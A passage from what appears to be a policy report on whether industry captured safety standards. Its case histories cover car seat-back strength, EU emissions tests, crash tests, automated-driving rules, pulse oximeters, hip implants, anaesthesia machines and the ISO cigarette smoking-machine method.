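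Borrowing from existing standards let officials publish the first rules in early February 1967, less than five months after the law passed. An SAE document already specified where to push on a part, how hard, and what counted as failure, so a laboratory could run the test straight away. Congress also set a second deadline, a year after the first, for new and revised standards that did not have to follow existing ones, so it seems to have regarded the borrowed rules as a starting point.

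NHTSA has estimated that federal standards saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. This is the regulator's estimate of its own work, and it includes later rules that SAE had no part in. Still, testable rules can save lives even when industry engineers wrote the first versions.

### Seat backs that give way

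When a car is hit from behind, it jolts forward and its seats push the occupants forward with it. If a seat back gives way, a belted driver can slide backwards out from under the belt and into the person behind, who may be a child.

Federal standard 207 requires a seat back to withstand a torque of 3,300 inch-pounds. The rule came from J879, a practice that SAE recommended in November 1963, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Seating Systems* (2024). The federal figure is more than a fifth below the 4,250 inch-pounds that J879 required, but the two requirements may have been about equally strict because they measured torque from different points. SAE used the point where the seat frame meets its adjusters, and the federal rule uses the occupant's hip, which is higher. A 165-pound push exerts 3,300 inch-pounds about a point 20 inches below it and 4,250 about a point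 just under 26 inches below it. The regulator gave no reason for the change, and SAE adopted the federal figure in 1968.

Both figures were low compared with the 100,000 inch-pounds that Derwyn Severy, who ran crash tests at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended in 1969. In 1976 Severy reported that seats from cars up to 30 years old were all about equally strong and substantially exceeded the federal requirement. They still could hold an occupant only in a light impact. The federal rule therefore required less strength than even the weakest manufacturer's seats had, which put it below the standards in the five-firm example.

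| Source of the figure | Torque on the seat back (inch-pounds) |
|---|---|
| SAE recommendation, 1963 (measured from a lower point) | 4,250 |
| Federal seat standard, since 1967 | 3,300 |
| Implied by the federal head-restraint standard of 1968 | 5,000 |
| Implied by the head-restraint standard of 2004 | 5,790 |
| Kenneth Saczalski's petition, 1989 | 56,000 |
| Severy's recommendation, 1969 | 100,000 |

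The table includes the head-restraint rules because a restraint on a weak seat back would fail the head-restraint test. The rules raised the legal minimum for seat-back strength but changed little, since the seats NHTSA tested before the 2004 upgrade were already well above the new minimum.

People have been trying to strengthen the rule for half a century. In 1974, after a petition from the Public Interest Research Group, NHTSA proposed a crash test in which a seat back could tilt by no more than 45 degrees. Experiments with dummies and human cadavers did not settle whether stiff or yielding seats were safer. In 1978 the agency ranked the proposal a low priority and asked for comments on its plan to drop it. It received none and dropped the proposal in 1979.

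Saczalski and another engineer, Alan Cantor, petitioned for stronger seats in 1989. Most carmakers objected. General Motors argued that the benefit would be very small, based on its own crash data, and Ford cited a study's prediction that rigid seats would make injuries worse, because a seat that bends absorbs energy. Mercedes-Benz supported a stricter rule, saying it already designed its seats to limit this danger. This fits Salop and Scheffman's theory, since the rule would have cost its rivals more, but Mercedes may equally have believed its seats were safer.

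The crash evidence was mixed. A study for NHTSA found that severe crashes made up about 5 per cent of rear impacts and that few injuries came from people hitting the rear compartment. Canada's transport department submitted 23 crashes in which seat backs had failed. Eleven involved ejections, and investigators blamed a collapsing front seat for the injuries of four of the five rear passengers. These cases show that the danger exists but not how common it is, because the department did not select them at random.

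The agency closed the matter in 2004 after 15 years of research. It could not establish that stronger seats were needed or rule out that they would cause more whiplash. It also declined to conclude that a change was unwarranted.

Congress revived the issue in 2021 by giving NHTSA two years to publish an advance notice, which asks for evidence before the agency proposes a rule. NHTSA published the notice in July 2024, about eight months late. In it, the agency partly granted newer petitions from Saczalski and Cantor and considered combining the seat and head-restraint rules, with tests at both low and high speed. NHTSA is required to issue a final rule only if it finds one that is practicable, objective and needed for safety.

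Little has followed so far. NHTSA amended the seat standard in June 2026, but its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 207; Seating Systems* (2026) only deletes an obsolete passage on school buses and leaves the 59-year-old figure of 3,300 inch-pounds unchanged. It was one of 14 rules that removed old text on the same day, according to the law firm Covington's review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). An executive order now requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one, which is unlikely to help a new seat test.

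The original figure does not pass Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture, because there is no evidence that industry acted to weaken it. Congress ordered officials to borrow from existing standards and gave them only a few months. For the decades since, the benchmark is the legal requirement that standards meet the need for safety, and a standard that 30-year-old seats exceeded did very little to meet that need. Carmakers had an interest in avoiding redesigns and said so in public comments, but it is unclear whether they changed the outcome. The regulator abandoned the 1974 proposal without hearing from any company, so inertia explains that decision at least as well as capture does.

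The carmakers' argument was also serious. In 2020, 1,296 people in cars and light trucks died in rear impacts, and nobody knows how many of them stronger seats would have saved. Some of the research that NHTSA reviewed attributes the worst injuries to the back of the car crushing into the cabin. Whiplash is far more common. NHTSA estimated in 2001 that rear impacts caused about 270,000 cases a year, so even a small rise could do real harm. The research may have dragged on because, as the agency acknowledges, the biology of whiplash remains poorly understood.

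A weak standard can also protect a company in court. In 1998 a petitioner named Hogan asked NHTSA to suspend the seat rule because manufacturers were citing it to defend their designs in lawsuits. Under American law, however, complying with a federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability, as NHTSA notes. *James Elliott Construction* suggests that the AI Act's presumption of conformity would probably not decide a customer's lawsuit either.

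### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Until 2017, new types of car in the EU had to pass a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, accelerating gently and only briefly reaching 120 kilometres per hour. The urban part of the cycle dated from 1970.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, compared cars' official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' fuel records. Real emissions were less than 10 per cent above the official figure for cars sold in 2001, and about 40 per cent above it by 2017.

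The gap grew while the test cycle barely changed, so an unrealistic test alone cannot explain the growth. Much of it came from manufacturers getting better at the test. They could legally prepare a car with hard tyres and little optional equipment, and use every tolerance in the procedure to their advantage.

Diesel cars had a similar problem with nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The EU limit from 2014 was 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the same group measured 15 modern diesel cars on the road that year, their emissions averaged about seven times the limit.

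The European Commission began work in 2011 on an on-road emissions test, in which the car carries portable instruments. Carmakers supplied much of the expertise and lobbied for generous tolerances. In October 2015 national governments agreed that new types of car could emit up to 2.1 times the nitrogen oxide limit on the road from 2017, and 1.5 times from 2020. For diesel cars, that meant 168 and then 120 milligrams per kilometre. The Commission had proposed lower multiples.

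Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory equipment, so some allowance made sense. The main argument for the higher initial factor was that redesigning engines takes time. But the Commission cut the later factor to 1.43 in 2018 and has reduced it further since, so the original allowance was larger than the instruments' inaccuracy justified in the long run.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the tolerances. In 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to relax a limit that legislators had set. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities were not entitled to sue, so it did not decide whether the Commission had that power.

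Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test and ran the full exhaust controls only then, which EU and American law already prohibited. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. Volkswagen passed by deceiving the regulator, whereas a weak test lets an honest manufacturer pass with a dirty car. A stricter limit would not have stopped the software, but an unpredictable road test makes such cheating harder. Some conduct was harder to classify. Many manufacturers reduced exhaust cleaning in cold weather and claimed that this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that software of this kind was generally illegal.

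The emissions tolerances come closer to proven capture than anything in the seat-back history. The law set a numerical limit, carmakers gained from exceeding it, and they pressed for permission to do so. Causation remains unproven, because governments with large car industries may have wanted to protect jobs whether or not anyone lobbied them. A European Parliament inquiry in 2017 blamed the slow arrival of road tests partly on reluctance to burden industry after the 2008 financial crisis. Inertia can explain why a driving cycle from 1970 survived, but not the tolerances, which officials chose afresh in 2015.

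### A crash test written by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American research body that car insurers fund. Insurers pay for injuries and wrecked cars, so they gain when a test exposes a dangerous design. The institute has no legal power over carmakers. It buys cars, crashes them and publishes ratings of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

The institute's first frontal test, in 1995, crashed cars into a barrier at 40 miles per hour, with 40 per cent of the car's width hitting the barrier. Fewer than 20 per cent of vehicles earned a good rating that year, but by 2012 virtually all did, according to an excerpt from the institute's report in Collision Repair Magazine's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*. The test therefore no longer helped buyers choose between cars or engineers improve them, so the institute investigated how people were still dying in cars with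 good ratings.

When a crash involves only a car's front corner, the impact can miss the car's main crash-absorbing structure. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a "small overlap" test, in which only 25 per cent of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Of the first 11 models tested, all mid-sized luxury cars, only three were rated good or acceptable. By mid-2016, more than a dozen carmakers had changed the structure of nearly a hundred models.

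Manufacturers improved the driver's side, which IIHS rated, but did not always make the same changes on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small sport utility vehicles that all had good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side, and the others ranged from poor to acceptable. Similarly, if a standard for CV-screening software tested only for differences between men and women, a vendor could correct those and leave a bias against older applicants.

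*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* tested whether the ratings predicted survival by dividing driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported crashes. It adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles that crashed. In frontal crashes, drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for vehicles rated acceptable and 5 per cent for those rated marginal, but the 5 per cent reduction was not statistically significant.

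IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) presents this as proof that the programme works. But the institute was evaluating its own test, and the comparison was not an experiment. Good-rated vehicles may also have had better brakes or airbags, which the adjustments would not fully account for. Still, the results fall in the order we would expect from a real effect, and a 12 per cent difference is substantial among cars that could all be sold legally.

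Inertia is enough to explain why the federal crash tests missed this danger. Carmakers had an interest in avoiding another test, but the case does not show that they had captured the federal tests, and there is no evidence here that they stopped the regulator from adding one. The institute's own 1995 test, which no carmaker wrote, missed the same danger for 17 years. The insurers had an advantage because they had a reason to keep looking for dangers after every car had passed.

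### Automated driving

Private committees have again written standards before regulators did. ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers dangers that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Engineers rate each danger by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could control it, and apply stricter methods to the worst dangers. But an automated car can cause a crash when nothing has broken, for example if its software mistakes a cyclist for a shadow.

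UL 4600 is a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, published in 2020 by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It requires a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a driving test that the vehicle must pass. A company could follow the standard carefully and still set itself a low safety target, although a competent assessor should question that target.

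No federal safety standard requires American companies to follow either document. Federal rules mostly concern the vehicle's equipment. In June 2026 the regulator proposed letting cars without human controls omit the brake pedal while keeping the same stopping distances. According to Covington, the regulator said that whether the software brakes at the right moment is a separate question that the brake standard does not address.

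On the same day, the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary scheme was not comprehensive enough. Companies must still report crashes, and in May the agency opened an investigation into the developer Avride after several crashes in Texas. A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require the agency to write safety rules for automated driving. If it passed with a short deadline, officials would probably turn to existing private standards, as they did in 1967. A 1995 law already requires federal agencies to use such standards or explain to Congress why they did not.

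In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved a global technical regulation on automated driving with American support, but the text has no legal force in the United States unless the American regulator adopts it through its own rulemaking. A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 treaty. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

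The new rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving software and to show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts depend more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. By contrast, the seat-back rule set one exact number that anyone could test but that hardly mattered.

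Carmakers took part in this work, but governments decided. OICA, the carmakers' international association, welcomed the drafts. In December 2025 it and CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, submitted papers to clarify the scope of the global regulation and a statement on the use of AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Canada and Germany submitted papers too. The titles do not show whether the industry's changes weakened the rules, but the public list names each paper's sponsor and numbers its revisions, so a researcher could compare those papers with the final text.

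On present evidence, the UN rules do not meet the test for capture. Carmakers may well prefer a safety case to a fixed pass mark, but their only recorded actions are open submissions, whose effect nobody has measured. There is also no agreed benchmark for how safe an automated car must be. Ignorance is a good explanation for the rules, since nobody can list every situation a car will meet on the road, but inertia is a poor one because the text is new.

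Much now depends on how authorities interpret the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a workshop began to exchange interpretations and propose amendments in October 2026, and OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies, were candidates for co-secretary. A guidance document submitted to the November session covers the evidence manufacturers should provide. Even if the text of the rule stays the same, an assessor who accepts thin evidence could make it as undemanding as the seat-back standard.

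## Case histories from medical devices

Medical devices are a closer precedent for AI than cars are, because EU device law, like the AI Act, uses harmonised standards that give a presumption of conformity. Hospitals also record what happens to patients, so researchers can compare how a device performed in a standards committee's test with how it performed in use.

In the EU, makers of all but the simplest devices must satisfy a notified body before they can sell them, and they usually rely on harmonised standards to do so. In the United States, most medium-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows the FDA that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The maker can support this claim by declaring that the device conforms to a standard the FDA recognises. If it uses another method, it has to justify that choice.

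Many of these standards come from committees of ISO and IEC. CEN often adopts the same texts in Europe, so one standard can serve both the US and European markets. Committee members include doctors, government officials, test laboratory staff and engineers who work for manufacturers. FDA employees sit on many of these committees, so the agency shares some responsibility for what the committees miss.

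### How far to reduce a risk

ISO 14971 describes how a manufacturer should identify the ways a device could hurt someone, estimate each risk, reduce it and check the result. It lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. An annex to the 2007 edition discussed reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the manufacturer to weigh the cost of a safeguard. The EU's 1993 medical device directive required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

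Suppose hospitals use 10,000 of a company's infusion pumps, and a fault causes two serious overdoses a year. A second sensor would prevent one of them and cost €400 per pump. The annex's approach would let the company argue that €4 million is too much to pay, but the Commission read the directive as requiring the company to fit the sensor.

In October 2010 the standard passed its regular review by a broad majority. A month later the Commission lodged a formal objection, which covered 11 device standards according to RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards*. The Commission wanted either the standards to be changed or companies to stop citing them in their technical files. *The undermining of the EU medtech industry*, a commentary in the same trade publication, accused the Commission of undermining the whole European system for regulating devices.

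In July 2012, CEN published a new European edition of ISO's *Medical devices* (2007). It left the requirements unchanged but replaced the annexes that map the standard to EU law. The new annexes listed seven ways the standard deviated from that law. Contrary to EU law, for example, the standard let a manufacturer discard negligible risks, and skip comparing risks with benefits if the device met the manufacturer's own criteria. The annexes also barred manufacturers and notified bodies from using cost to decide when a risk was low enough. The annexes still strongly recommended the standard, because authorities had found that companies using it complied better with the law.

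Industry replied through the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). Of the working group's 18 named members, six came from notified bodies and 12 from manufacturers or their trade associations, including three from Philips. The group argued that reducing risk "as far as possible" has no natural end and could make devices too expensive for many patients. It also had a good legal point, because the directive's preamble required readers to take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The group conceded that companies must not trade safety against business interests, but it still let them stop reducing a risk once it was "acceptable" by criteria that often came from other standards.

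The Commission did not accept the paper. But the paper advised assessors at notified bodies, which inspect manufacturers' files, to check whether a company had reduced its risks to an acceptable level "in the sense of this guidance paper". Where assessors followed that advice, the Commission's stricter reading would have had less effect on the devices than on the annexes.

Legislators largely settled the argument in 2017. The new device regulations require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", as the European Commission (2021) summarised the rule. Manufacturers got the limit they had asked for, but it depends on the patient's benefit and does not mention the manufacturer's costs. The pump company would have to fit its sensor, but not an alarm so sensitive that nurses switched it off.

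Bringing the standard into line with the new law took longer. ISO revised it in 2019, but CEN published the European edition without the legal annexes because comments from an independent review took time to resolve, according to BSI's *Relationship between the revised risk management standard and European regulatory requirements*. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* reports that a later amendment added annexes for the new regulations without changing the technical content. The Commission cited the amended standard in May 2022, more than 11 years after its objection.

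Manufacturers plainly wanted room to consider cost and organised to defend it, but that does not prove they had captured the standard in the first place. ISO wrote it for countries with many different laws, some of which accept the "reasonably practicable" test, and the directive's own preamble made the benchmark debatable. Neither side showed how many patients the looser wording had harmed. The Commission found the problem by comparing the standard with the directive, much as it later compared texts when it rejected ISO's idea of risk for AI.

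### Oxygen readings in darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two colours differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the device can estimate the oxygen level without a blood sample. Skin pigment also absorbs light and can make the estimate too high.

To test an oximeter, a laboratory gives healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen and compares the device's readings with blood from an artery. It then combines all the errors into one figure, the root mean square:

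A = √(sum of (reading − true value)² / number of readings).

The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), gives an error of 3 percentage points or less as typical for an ordinary finger clip. It recommends testing on at least 10 volunteers, with at least 200 pairs of readings. At least two volunteers, or 15 per cent if that is more, should be "darkly pigmented", a term the guidance does not define.

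A device can pass this test even if it is badly inaccurate on dark skin. Suppose its readings for eight light-skinned volunteers are right on average, with a typical error of 2 points either way. Its readings for two dark-skinned volunteers scatter just as much but are also 4 points too high on average. The error figure for the dark-skinned pair alone is 4.5, well over the limit, but the figure for all ten volunteers is 2.7, so the device passes. With five volunteers in each group, the figure would be 3.5 and the device would fail.

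Sources disagree about what the international oximeter standard, ISO 80601-2-61, required at the time. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, report that it required only 10 people and set no rule on skin tone. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* attributes the minimum of two dark-skinned volunteers to the standard's 2017 edition as well. The FDA's guidance refers to the ISO test and adds its own sentence on pigmentation, which suggests that the ISO text lacked one. On either account, a ten-person test did not have to include more than two dark-skinned people.

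In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples that hospitals had already taken. When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92 to 96 per cent, the true level was dangerously low (below 88 per cent) in 11.7 per cent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 per cent for white patients. A doctor who relied on the device could have sent some of these patients home without oxygen. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, repeats the study's figures.

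Most of these patients were very ill, but *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* later reported the same gap on ordinary wards of American veterans' hospitals. Race is also only a rough guide to skin colour, so Martin and colleagues used a spectrophotometer to measure the skin colour of 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five oximeters that the National Health Service had lent to people with covid-19 at home.

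On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in darker skin than in lighter skin. The home scheme told patients to seek help at 94 per cent or below, and even a small difference in readings moves many people across a fixed threshold. When the true level was 92 per cent or less, the five devices showed more than 94 per cent in 1 to 27 per cent of measurements for lighter skin and in 8 to 62 per cent for darker skin. The patients were on ventilators, so the rates at home may have been different. The devices also gave more false alarms for people with lighter skin.

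FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) recommends testing a device on at least 150 volunteers, with at least a quarter from each of three groups on a ten-shade skin-tone scale. It also recommends that manufacturers show the device works about equally well across the groups. MedTech Dive's summary of the change and a Lancet Global Health commission's report, *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, both compare the larger numbers with the roughly ten people in the old test. The commission observed that two people with dark skin are too few to reveal a difference.

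A hypothetical example shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose a device reads 1.5 points too high in dark skin, and its average error also varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Rule | Smallest study | People in the darkest group | Chance that the study detects the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, 2013 | 10 | 2 | About 20% |
| Draft of the ISO standard, 2025 | 24 | 6 | About 35% |
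| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | 150 | 38 | About 99% |

The first row compares the two dark-skinned volunteers with the other eight, and the other rows compare equal-sized groups with the darkest and lightest skin. The ISO figures come from *Laser-based pulse oximetry*. ISO published the final standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April. Compared with the 2017 edition, it requires more volunteers, a wider range of skin tones and better overall accuracy, and manufacturers must now calculate how much the error varies with skin pigment.

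The FDA has yet to finish its own revision. Its draft missed a 2024 target, according to MedTech Dive, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* then listed oximeters only as "under construction". In October 2026 the agency put the final version on its second-tier list for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It publishes documents on that list if resources permit. Until the final version is published, the 2013 recommendation of two dark-skinned volunteers still applies.

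This looks more like an oversight that the regulator shared than capture. Manufacturers had an interest in small studies, since each volunteer needs a tube in an artery and a doctor standing by. But there is no record that they pressed for ten people, and the FDA wrote the same number into its own guidance. The private committee has since moved faster than the regulator.

Clinicians had reported false pulse oximeter readings in dark skin since the 1990s, according to Sleep Review, and a laboratory study had measured the bias by 2005. The FDA mentioned skin pigment in 2013, so it clearly knew that pigment might matter. An analysis by Ferryman and colleagues, also reported in Sleep Review, found that few manufacturers tested for the bias. By then everyone involved could have known of the problem, but nobody had to act on it because devices could still reach the market by passing the old test.

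### Hip implants that wore out early

An artificial hip is a ball on a stem that turns in a cup. In the 2000s many surgeons chose implants with a metal ball and a metal cup, hoping they would outlast implants with plastic cups in younger, more active patients. Large metal balls were also less likely to slip out of the cup. But some of these hips shed metal particles as the ball and cup rubbed together, and the particles damaged the surrounding muscle and bone.

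Laboratories measure wear in hip implants on a machine that imitates walking. The main standard, ISO 14242-1, specifies one step per second and a load that peaks at 3,000 newtons, about four times the weight of a 75-kilogram person. A typical test, such as the one in *Reduced polyethylene wear in dual mobility versus single mobility hip implants*, runs for five million steps with the cup tilted at the equivalent of 45 degrees in the body. The review *Navigation-Assisted and Robotic Total Hip, Knee, and Unicompartmental Arthroplasty* (2026) points out that the ball stays centred in the cup throughout.

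In a real hip, the surgeon may have set the cup at a steeper angle than the standard test uses, or the ball may drift slightly out of the cup as the leg swings and hit the rim when the foot lands. The load then falls on a narrow edge, where the film of fluid that protects the surfaces breaks down. *Effect of femoral head size on the wear of metal on metal* (Al-Hajjar, Fisher and colleagues, 2012) notes that metal hips wore very little in standard simulators, but implants removed from patients showed widely varying and sometimes severe wear.

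Tilting the cup in the simulator did not fully reproduce the damage. Letting the ball drift off centre reproduced more of it, at least for ceramic hips, whose wear rose from about 0.1 cubic millimetres per million steps to between 1.24 and 1.74. Drift also mattered more than tilt for metal hips, according to the 2026 review.

National registries, which record each implant and any later operation to replace it, showed how often some designs failed. The best-known case is the ASR, a metal hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in December 2009, after the national registry reported high failure rates, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000. Data from the registry for England and Wales showed that 12 to 13 per cent needed replacing within five years. Health services typically expect more than 90 per cent of hips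 to last ten years.

Smith and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that the problem went beyond one brand. Among younger women in the same registry, 6.1 per cent of metal hips with a 46-millimetre ball needed replacing within five years, against 1.6 per cent of hips with a smaller metal ball in a plastic cup. Patients with larger metal balls had been at higher risk for years before it was detectable in the data.

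The wear test had agreed well with patients' results for some older designs and materials, according to *Enhancing the safety and reliability of joint replacement implants*, but it could not predict which hips would wear out or reliably tell good designs from bad ones. The committee could have learned of a harsher test by 2000, when researchers at Leeds had shown that letting the ball drift off centre reproduced the damage seen in ceramic hips. The ASR went on sale in 2003, and ISO did not publish a separate test for loading on the rim until 2018. The main test still uses a fixed, simplified walk, and *Effects of Physiological Loading from Patient-Derived Activities of Daily Living* (2025) argues that it misses the pauses and changes of speed in real movement.

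Manufacturers benefited from a test that their hips passed easily, but there is no evidence here that they kept a harsher test out of the standard. A smooth, repeatable walk makes it easier for different laboratories to get the same result, which is a good reason for a committee to choose it. American rules added to the damage by allowing the FDA to clear the ASR total hip through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial, so the implant's first large test took place in the patients who received it.

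Registries reveal faults slowly, because thousands of people must receive a bad implant before its failure rate stands out. The figures can also reflect the surgeon's skill or the patient's age, and a patient in pain who never has another operation doesn't count as a failure. But registries record how a product performs whether or not the committee anticipated the danger. Hospital blood samples provided the same kind of record for oximeters. CV filters leave no comparable record, because a recruiter rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

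### Anaesthesia machines

Anaesthetists began to study their own accidents before most of medicine did. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues asked anaesthetists to describe errors and near misses, and in 1978 reported on 359 preventable incidents. Human error played a part in 82 per cent, while outright equipment failure accounted for only 14 per cent. Breathing tubes came apart, and people changed the gas flow by accident. Turning the wrong knob could give a patient almost pure nitrous oxide.

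An American standard for anaesthesia machines, written by anaesthetists and manufacturers, followed in 1979. It dealt with such mistakes through design, requiring the oxygen knob to have a shape that users could recognise by touch and the machine to cut the flow of nitrous oxide if the oxygen supply failed. Doctors could tell the committee which mistakes they made, and manufacturers knew which safeguards they could build reliably. Defenders of industry's role have this kind of knowledge in mind.

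Equipment injuries became rarer. Researchers who reviewed American malpractice claims found that gas delivery equipment was involved in about 1 per cent of anaesthesia claims from the 2000s, a smaller share than in earlier decades. Hospitals were replacing old machines during those years, but they were also buying better monitors and improving training, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the standard.

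The figures on deaths come from a related set of rules, adopted by Harvard's hospitals in 1985, that required anaesthetists to monitor patients' breathing and circulation continuously. John Eichhorn reported in 1989 that relatively healthy patients had suffered 10 serious anaesthetic accidents, five of them fatal, in 757,000 operations before the rules, and one accident, which was not fatal, in the 244,000 operations that followed. If the true accident rate had not changed, a result at least this good would still occur about one time in five. A Danish-led randomised trial of pulse oximetry in more than 20,000 surgical patients, published in 1993, found no difference in deaths, although the monitor helped staff notice many more cases of low oxygen. Deaths from anaesthesia were already so rare that even a trial of that size could have missed a real benefit.

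Anaesthetists also had a financial reason to want strict rules. They made up about 3 per cent of the doctors covered by the Harvard hospitals' insurer but accounted for about 12 per cent of its payouts, and premiums fell as claims declined. Manufacturers also faced lawsuits when a machine delivered the wrong gas, because the injury was sudden and easy to trace. An oximeter that read 2 points too high in a Black patient caused no such sudden, traceable injury, and its maker could go on selling it.

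## Company documents on the cigarette test method

Unlike the car and medical-device cases, the cigarette case has a record of what manufacturers intended. In 1998 the big American cigarette companies settled lawsuits with Minnesota and other states under terms that required them to make internal files public. Some of the files concern the ISO committee that decides how laboratories measure tar and nicotine.

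### How the machine smokes a cigarette

EU law limits the smoke of one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. Laboratories check this with a smoking machine. They first keep the cigarettes at about 22 degrees and 60 per cent humidity for at least 48 hours, so that damp or dry tobacco doesn't distort the result. The machine then draws a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. It stops when the burning end is 3 millimetres from the paper that covers the filter, according to *Evaluation of an online, real-time, soft-photon ionisation time-of-flight mass spectrometer*. A pad catches the particles in the smoke, and the tar is the weight of those particles minus their water and nicotine.

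Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, which let in fresh air during each puff and dilute the smoke. The ISO machine leaves these holes open, but a smoker's fingers and lips often cover them. If the holes supply 80 per cent of a 35-millilitre puff, the machine draws 28 millilitres of air through the holes and only 7 through the burning tobacco. A smoker who covers every hole and takes the same puff gets 35 millilitres of smoke, five times as much. A 55-millilitre puff gives nearly eight times as much, and smokers also puff more often than the machine, which puffs once a minute.

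More intensive test methods allow for this. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives typical settings, with a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds and all the ventilation holes blocked. In 2018 RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, used a Canadian method of this kind on 100 brands. It measured 2 to 26 times as much tar as the manufacturers had reported under the ISO method, 2 to 17 times as much nicotine and 2 to 20 times as much carbon monoxide.

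RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) reports tests of every brand of filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands, 20 cigarettes from each, using the World Health Organization's version of the intensive method. All exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide. Only three brands met the nicotine limit, and only after RIVM allowed for measurement error.

| Brand | Tar reported under the ISO method (mg) | Tar under the intensive method (mg) |
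|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 |
| Karelia S Crème | 3 | 30 |
| Marlboro Gold | 8 | 22 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 |
| Gauloises Brunes | 10 | 17 |

When the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a very similar method in 1967, it said the aim was to determine what a machine generates, not what a person inhales. RIVM's results cast doubt even on using the figures to rank brands, which this view still allows. Karelia S Crème has less than a third of the tar of Gauloises Brunes by the ISO method, but about three-quarters more than Gauloises Brunes by the intensive method.

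The intensive method doesn't exactly copy how people smoke either, since few smokers cover every hole on every puff. One can also reasonably object to comparing its results with the legal limits, because legislators chose 10 milligrams for a law that prescribed the ISO machine. The limit arguably applies only to results from that method, as the Dutch cigarette manufacturers' association later argued in court, and a different method might need a different limit. But the same law defines emissions as what a cigarette releases when someone uses it as intended, and the ISO machine measures that badly.

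### Inside the ISO committee

Bialous and Yach searched the released files for references to ISO and published what they found in *Tobacco Control* in 2001. The ISO committee, TC 126, got most of its research and draft methods from CORESTA, a scientific organisation that cigarette companies dominated. In a 1993 letter, an employee of Philip Morris Europe told a senior manager that the industry controlled CORESTA completely and made up about 80 per cent of the committee. The employee advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. The committee's chair, P. I. Adams, had worked for Imperial Tobacco and was credited with inventing a type of ventilated filter.

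Other files record how the companies dealt with outsiders. In 1996 some government laboratories wanted a say in the test methods. CORESTA's minutes on roll-your-own cigarettes record a proposal to invite such laboratories to help validate a method after CORESTA had settled it. According to a 1990 Philip Morris document, working through an international body had an advantage because governments often accepted a "precooked" solution from a credible organisation without changes, whereas local officials might listen to anti-smoking groups.

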